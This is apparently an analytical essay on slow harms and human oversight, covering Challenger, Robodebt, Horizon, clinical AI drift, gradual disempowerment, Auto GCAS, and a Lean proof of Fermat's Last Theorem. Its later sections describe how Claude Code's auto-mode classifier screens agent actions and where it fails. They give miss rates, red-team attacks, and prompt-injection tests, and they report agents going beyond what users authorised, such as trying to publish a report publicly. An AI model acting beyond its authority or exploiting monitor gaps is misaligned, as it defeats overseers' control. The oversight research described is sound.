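An organisation could set a threshold in advance, such as an error rate of 1.5 per cent, and report each month whether the system has crossed it. A yes-or-no report is better for getting attention than for measuring change, because it contains less information than the error rate itself and can make a smooth trend look like a sudden break.

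### How organisations lose the baseline

If 15 per cent of a company's staff leave each year, only about a fifth of the people who saw a system at its launch will still be there ten years later. Their replacements will regard the system's state when they arrived as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this effect in his own field in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of scientists judged fish stocks against those at the start of their own careers, so a long decline looked short to each of them.

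Written records can prevent this, but only if somebody made them at the start. Without a well-measured old error rate, the company has to estimate both the old rate and the new one. To establish a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent, staff then need about 128,000 checked cases from before the change and the same number from after it, and each set takes seven years to collect at 50 cases a day.

Organisations can also shift their standards while keeping excellent records. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the years before the accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

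The engineers had designed the joint assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one, but concluded that the ring had enough margin to work anyway. After later flights they found more erosion, then soot that had blown past the first ring, and in 1985 damage to a second ring. Each time they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the shuttle to fly. They came to expect the kinds of damage they had accepted on earlier flights.

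Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, the engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks and hid nothing, and each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one. A newcomer comparing 1985 with the original design might have been shocked, but the procedures did not require anyone to make that comparison.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more blame on management and poor communication. It also found that no one had made full use of the data. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to launch. The discussion of past temperatures focused on flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four launches below 65 °F (18 °C) but on only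 three of about twenty warmer ones.

Past success was also weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but a vehicle with a 12 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would have about a one in twenty chance of the same record.

Vaughan studied a case whose ending everyone knew, and hindsight makes the fatal compromise stand out from the many harmless ones. Organisations often relax a standard because experience has shown that it was stricter than necessary. This kind of learning is hard to tell from drift while it is happening. It helps to ask whether anyone tested the new limit or just exceeded the old one without noticing any harm. A company that accepts an error rate of 1.1 per cent because last year's 1.05 per cent caused no complaints has not tested the new limit.

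### Processes longer than a human life

Yampolskiy's premise is that very slow processes can outlast any human observer. Institutions, however, have monitored some slow processes for nearly a human lifetime. In March 1958, the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and his son Ralph has continued the record since Keeling died in 2005. In the early years, the concentration rose by less than one part per million a year, while it rose and fell by about six with the seasons. Nobody could have spotted the trend by comparing one month with the next. Over the whole record, the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420.

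The Keelings' programme had a fixed baseline, because later scientists kept the 1958 readings instead of replacing them with a recent average. It had a stable measure, because staff repeatedly checked their instruments against reference gases, so readings from 1960 and 2020 are comparable. It also had someone whose job was to look. That last condition was the most fragile, and budget cuts interrupted the measurements for part of 1964.

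An organisation overseeing an AI system could meet the same conditions. It could save the system's early outputs and a fixed set of test cases, grade new outputs by the old definitions, and assign a named person to report on the comparison every year. Yampolskiy's own list of monitoring types includes "slow monitoring", periodic evaluation over an extended time. The premise therefore holds for individuals but not for well-run institutions, at least over decades. It is unknown whether AI developers can be that kind of institution. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, and companies change their products, owners and priorities much faster than observatories do.

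People can also notice a slow change and still fail to stop it. They have had clear evidence for more than half a century that atmospheric carbon dioxide is rising, and they have not stopped the rise.

This kind of monitoring fails most badly when nobody knew what to measure. Keeling knew he wanted to measure carbon dioxide, but the founders of the Rothamsted experimental farm in England, who began their long-running field trials in 1843, could not have known that later scientists would want to measure dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Because Rothamsted had stored samples of its soil and crops, Kjeller, Jones and colleagues could analyse them and recover a baseline that nobody had recorded (*Increases in the Polychlorinated Dibenzo-p-dioxin and -furan Content of Soils and Vegetation since the 1840s*, 1991).

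The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep the raw material, not just the scores. Yampolskiy suggests keeping logs from the system's creation onward, which would do this. He also quotes an argument that developers who can reproduce a system's earlier states exactly could examine them with better tools invented later. Full logs are expensive, and those that contain users' conversations raise privacy problems, so companies have reasons to delete them.

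Even a perfect log covers only the system. If an AI tutor slowly makes students worse at working alone, the log will contain every lesson but not how well students worked alone before they had the tutor. Somebody has to measure that beforehand. Once every student has a tutor, it may be too late to find a comparison group.

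## Slow harm from automated and AI systems

Two of the best-documented slow harms from automation, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system, did not involve AI. Robodebt applied simple arithmetic to welfare records, and Horizon was an accounting system. Both harmed people for years, and public inquiries have since established much about who knew of the harm and when.

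### Robodebt

The Australian government used Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. The scheme therefore spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a likely debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits, correctly reporting no income. They earned A$26,000 that year, which averaging spreads across all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They seem to have failed to report A$13,000, and to prove otherwise they may have to find payslips that are several years old.

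The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the pilot began in April 2015. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and the commission describes how officials put such concerns aside. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. From March 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal but kept raising debts against other people in the same way.

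The Australian government stopped relying solely on income averaging in November 2019, about a week before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Outside watchdogs had not stopped the scheme either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

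### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, had to make up any shortfall. Software errors caused Horizon to show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters and often prosecuted them.

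Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in north Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall in 2000, soon after the Post Office's Horizon system reached his branch. In early 2004 an independent computer expert examined the system for a court case about another branch and concluded that it was defective. The Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting people. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, an average of more than one a week.

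In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Branches were still using a later version of the system in 2025.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. The public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. The inquiry is examining what senior executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when, but it had published only the first volume by July 2026.

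| | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2015 (pilot) | 1999 |
| Early complaints | 2016 | 2000 |
| Early formal warning | late 2014, from government lawyers | early 2004, from an independent expert |
| End | November 2019 | 2015 for the prosecutions |
| Time from that warning to the end | about five years | about eleven years |

### Detecting the harm and believing it

Almost none of the delay in Robodebt was in detecting the problem, because the legal warning came before the pilot. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the commission as finding that the scheme was known to conflict with social security law from the start.

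Horizon is a less clear-cut case. Each sub-postmaster could see only one branch, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Somebody had to compare the complaints, and the Post Office was in the best position to do it. Its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in the Post Office (2025) apology that it "did not listen to postmasters".

An organisation can check complaints, though it can't believe them all, because people who really owe money or have stolen it complain too. Suppose averaging produced a wrong debt in one case in three. If officials had picked 20 debts at random and recalculated them from payslips, the chance of finding no mistakes would have been (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. The faults here were so large that a few days' work could have exposed them, so the statistical difficulty of spotting a small shift didn't matter.

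Both organisations instead left it to the people they accused to prove the system wrong. People accused under Robodebt needed old payslips to do this. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence about Horizon. Both organisations also had a reason not to look for errors. The Australian cabinet had adopted Robodebt as a budget measure, and the Post Office relied on Horizon for its accounts. Only the courts, which could force them to answer, settled the matter.

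These cases are famous partly because the organisations resisted for so long. When staff fix a fault within a month of a complaint, nobody holds an inquiry, so the two scandals cannot show how often organisations ignore warnings.

### Models that become less accurate

An AI model can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the world it describes changes. Hospitals are a good place to study this because they record both the predictions and what happened to the patients.

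The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which patients are most likely to be hospitalized or die. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans and found that the algorithm's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome, had declined. The number of false positives also rose, according to the 2026 review *From model failure to system harm*.

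The agency records more than five million of these observations a year, so in about five days it collects as many cases as the company in the earlier example could check in three and a half years. It must then wait to learn what happened to the patients. Somebody still has to make the comparison, but the data for it are available for a system this large.

People can also compare the wrong thing. Suppose a model starts predicting twice each patient's true risk, such as 20 per cent for someone whose risk is 10 per cent. It still ranks the patients in the right order, so its *discrimination*, the ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients, is unchanged. But its *calibration*, the match between the predicted risks and how often the event happens, has worsened. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, they will now treat many people who don't need it.

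In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in clinical use at a large healthcare organisation. None performed as well as it had in testing before deployment, and calibration often drifted before discrimination did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs and late data were early warnings that staff could see immediately, but checks against patients' outcomes had to wait until those outcomes were documented.

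Four anonymous systems in one organisation are a small sample. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that developers had retrained, so the result applies to models that were not retrained.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can hide a model's decline. Researchers trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a bed, then ran it on data from the next six years. Its average discrimination score rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, where 1 is perfect, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the model's initial error because it comes from the training data. Still, a manager who watched only the discrimination score would have seen an improvement. Retraining the model every six months raised that score to 0.893,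 and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

Decline is common but not inevitable. A widely quoted study by Vela and colleagues found that 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that this figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will fail. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026), a model that predicts deaths after surgery lost only a little accuracy when a hospital began using it live.

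A successful model can also look worse than it is. If it warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. To tell whether treatment prevented the deterioration or the prediction was wrong, the hospital needs to know what staff did after each warning.

Few hospitals have published reports on how they watch for decline in their AI systems, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose *State of the AI* describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms. Taking people out of the process makes monitoring harder. Radiologists usually catch mistakes by comparing their reports with one another's, which they can't do if an AI system reports "normal" chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore suggests having radiologists read a random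 selection of these X-rays anyway.

### Overseers who lose their skill

Random re-reading works only if the radiologists can still read X-rays well. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

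Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

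The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the comparison covered only six months in one country, so the season or the mix of patients might explain some of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of loss.

If the loss is real, the doctors would have had trouble noticing it. Each did about 34 unassisted examinations after the AI arrived. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients, and at the new rate in seven or eight. Nobody could distinguish such a small difference from bad luck without pooling the doctors' figures.

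By contrast, the newer study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

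Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. Any loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring for a hospital that wants to do so, but less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer has to judge the system while working with it every day.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is roughly compatible with a fall from 28 to 23 per cent, or a rise to 31. Those doctors had not found more growths with AI, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case their own skill was unlikely to fade.

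Losing a skill matters when an overseer needs it to check an AI. A sailor with GPS can do without navigating by the stars, but an overseer who can no longer spot growths cannot tell whether the hospital's AI has started to miss them, which is when the hospital most needs the check.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power.

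Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He worried that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. Over time, human judgement might become unable to compete with systems that pursue measurable goals.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In his view, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies.

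Historians disagree about that, and the evidence is mixed. Governments that live on oil revenue have often been undemocratic, which fits the premise, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, so this spending doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

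The next premise is that AI will become a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including making decisions, creating culture and keeping people company. Competition then pushes organisations to use it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. As in Vaughan's account of the space shuttle, each step can look reasonable to the people taking it.

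The argument also depends on the losses reinforcing one another. Workers who lose their bargaining power would normally vote for protection. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to these workers, and AI-generated media may influence what they ask for.

The last step, from a large loss to a permanent one, has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not prove either, since people depend completely on electricity grids and still vote out governments that run the grids badly.

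### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the capital when they no longer earn wages. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earn. Most people might lose power, but it would go to a small group of owners and officials. He thinks that everyone losing power would probably require misaligned AI systems, which do not pursue what their users want. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

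Supporters of the argument reply that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people without wages would rely on it even more. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that this example counts against the argument because English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have overlooked.

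The two sides make different assumptions about alignment. An AI system could follow its ministry's rules perfectly and still strengthen the ministry at the expense of the minister and the public. Davidson asks why the minister would not notice this and change the system's instructions. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI makes better decisions on their behalf.

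Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out resistance. He says they contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise long before that happens, and the outcome could be open conflict instead of a quiet decline. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends today's trends, but it does not establish that the resistance would win. Jedlička presents his historical examples as illustrations, not predictions.

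Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Robodebt and Horizon offer some support, because people did eventually stop the harm. But they needed independent courts, lawyers and journalists, and the victims still mattered to politicians as voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these safeguards would also weaken. Time therefore helps only if institutions outside the process keep their power while it goes on.

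### Measuring influence

Counting how many people use AI does not answer that question. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all the code may have gained power over the result. Researchers made several more specific attempts to answer the question in 2026.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

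In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so a company that watches satisfaction scores could mistake the problem for success. But a single chat can show only what happens to one person, and the larger argument is about institutions.

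In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure for institutions based on counting *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is still entirely human. Three others include both AI systems, which can settle a vote with just one person's agreement.

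Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence: fewer decision-makers may be human, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI systems may control which options people see. The third is the hardest to measure. If an AI system picks three of fifty proposals and five people vote on those three, people cast every vote, but the system has already ruled out 47 proposals.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture that covers who produces cultural works, who selects what audiences see, how much time people spend with other people, and how varied the AI-generated works are. Human oversight of selection counts as meaningful only if people overrule the algorithm at some minimum rate. This requirement is flawed because a good algorithm needs few corrections, and staff with a quota can meet it by overruling the algorithm at random.

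### What an overseer would have to track

To notice these changes, overseers would need measurements from outside the AI system. A hospital would need to track patient outcomes and regularly test how doctors perform without AI on a sample of cases, while they still use it for the rest. A government department could measure how long officials take to apply a tribunal's ruling to everyone in the same position. In the Robodebt case, that delay would have grown for more than two and a half years from March 2017.

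For society as a whole, Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking who belongs to the decisive coalitions over time and whether organisations could still return decisions to people. An organisation could test its own ability to do this directly by having a department work without its AI system for one week each year and recording how many cases it completes and how many it gets wrong. If the backlog from that week is larger each year, returning decisions to people is becoming harder, even if the department's normal results are excellent. The first test is best done early, while the staff who did the job without AI are still there.

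*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also recommends testing overseers with planted errors. One reader replied that this would miss institutions that recognise a failure but respond slowly or not at all, perhaps because they fear legal liability. To catch that, the test would have to continue after someone raises the alarm and measure how long it takes someone with the power to stop the system to do so.

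## What narrow automatic monitors can do

People respond too slowly to some harms. They overlook others because there is too much to read or the change is too gradual. A narrow monitor is an automatic checker built to detect a limited set of faults. It can check every action without tiring, but it covers only the faults its designers thought of.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may pass out from high g-forces, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

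Older systems mainly gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why warnings did not solve the problem. They are prone to false alarms, which reduce pilots' trust. Pilots also don't always recognise a warning or fly the right escape manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and steers it away. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system, which entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. When a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a high-speed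 manoeuvre, Auto GCAS rolled the diving jet upright and began to pull up, and the student came round and pulled up harder.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated and seem to be several years old, so the totals may well be higher now.

Auto GCAS deliberately waits until there is almost no time left. Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. One of the 5 g only offsets gravity, which leaves about 4 g to bend the jet's path into a curve of radius

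r = v² / 4g ≈ 1,020 metres

The jet loses r(1 − cos 30°), or about 140 metres, before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres. The recovery must therefore start by a height of about 240 metres, 2.4 seconds before impact. The average driver takes 2.7 seconds to begin responding to a takeover alert, so a warning at that point would probably be useless.

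Starting earlier would leave more margin, but it would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. The designers' first priority was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was not to get in the way of the mission, and their third was to avoid the collision. To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues describe the result as a "nuisance budget", the time in which Auto GCAS has to act, after a rescue would no longer annoy the pilot and before it would be too late.

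Ranking crash avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off if they don't trust it, and then it can't save anyone. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

Air Combat Command, which runs much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, reports that tests had produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure by the autumn of 2010. If real emergencies were like the tests, the failure rate would almost certainly be below 0.2 per cent.

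Real emergencies may differ, though. As AFRL explains, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so a wrong position or a ridge missing from the database could lead to a wrong prediction. It also doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft, for which Lockheed Martin and the government developed a separate system. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the ground collisions in the historical record, but pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively and get into situations not in that record.

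### Checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof checker can verify that a piece of work is correct even when it is far too long for anyone to read.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it intensively, and after two months a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to fix.

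In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 20 working years to read it all.

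People don't have to check each step of a proof written in Lean, because a small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that each one follows from a definition or a rule. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an agent might write the numbers as 2j and 2k, add them to get 2j + 2k, and rewrite that as 2(j + k). The agent's reasons for choosing those steps don't affect the check. If one step is invalid, the whole proof fails, however convincing the rest looks.

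This checking is not especially fast. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the agents' code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, this took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, on a computer with 96 processor cores. But a proof does no harm while people wait for the check to finish.

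The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people intended. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an agent could prove that it does.

This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line. A comparator program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, which mathematicians had already accepted. Someone also has to check that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions, since Lean lets users mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof contains no such placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

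Software is harder to specify. In a discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven posted in 2026, a reader points out that the two bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. One would have let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

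The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two, six days apart, that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A researcher had found one of them with help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), that bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, but the notes for the next release (2026) say that the other bug did. Programmers have written several independent kernels, and Lean (2026) notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss, although two kernels can also fail together.

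Buzzard therefore looked for signs that the agents had cheated. He asked an AI agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then read the roughly 100 lines it found. They defined a harmless convenience, and he concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely. The check was not fully independent, because an agent chose the lines, but it is a good example of how to use a little human attention to check a very large piece of work.

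Mathlib still can't take the code. Its maintainers do not currently accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. The Next Web reports that about 3,000 proposed changes to the library are already open. The agents wrote the proof and the kernel checked it, but people who want to build on it still have to read it.

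### Reading an agent's actions

Most of what AI agents do has no formal statement to check. For example, whether an agent may delete a file depends on what the user asked for and who else needs the file. Auto mode, the automatic check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests, uses a language model to make these judgements.

Anthropic lets some actions skip the classifier, the model that decides whether to block them. An agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files within the user's project because version-control software keeps the old versions. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier. On a quick first pass, it outputs only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step in a second pass before deciding.

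In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and prompted the user to decide what to do.

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
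| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

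The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, because a web page or file might contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. The classifier made more mistakes when Anthropic left this material in. But the classifier also loses some useful information. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

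By August 2026, Anthropic had also run auto mode on the dangerous commands it had planted in its experiment with human testers. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them, far more than the testers had, and did as well in long sessions as in short ones.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to invent attacks that the classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but it missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught before. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

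Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence that auto mode prevents hijacking. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack each of several Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest models with it off, so those models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own.

An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). Some of the missed actions were of kinds that skip the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70 per cent of the excessive actions that should have reached it. The researchers deliberately used many vague requests, which make it hard for anyone to say what the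 user has authorised. An AI model first judged which actions were excessive, and people checked its decisions. Ordinary users probably face a miss rate below 81 per cent, but a company whose staff give vague instructions shouldn't count on a rate as low as 17 per cent.

### Blocking and after-the-fact monitors

Auto mode is a blocking monitor, which means that an action must pass it before taking effect. An after-the-fact monitor reads the record later.

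Only a blocking monitor can prevent immediate, permanent harm, because it checks each action before the action runs. This delays every action. If a check takes half a second, an agent that takes 10,000 actions one after another spends about 83 minutes waiting. The monitor also has to approve or block each action without data on its results.

An after-the-fact monitor can run slowly and examine the outcome as well as the action. It can also compare thousands of sessions, which may reveal drift that no single action would. Anthropic used this approach to grade sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the modes, so differences in the users and their tasks may explain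 some of the gap.

The drawback is delay. If a monitor reads the record once an hour and staff need 30 minutes to respond to an alert, the harm must stay reversible for at least an hour and a half. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with AI assistance, but too late to keep the agents from gaining administrator access.

It therefore makes sense to block actions that are hard to undo and review the rest afterwards. Claude Code applies this principle by letting agents edit project files without a check. It also uses both methods when an agent delegates part of a job to a helper agent. The classifier can block the delegation before the helper starts, which is necessary because the main agent's instructions replace the user's messages in the helper's session, so everything the helper does would look authorised. After the helper finishes, the classifier checks the full list of its actions,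 but can then only attach a warning to the results.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The company has an excellent monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 500 is real.

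In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

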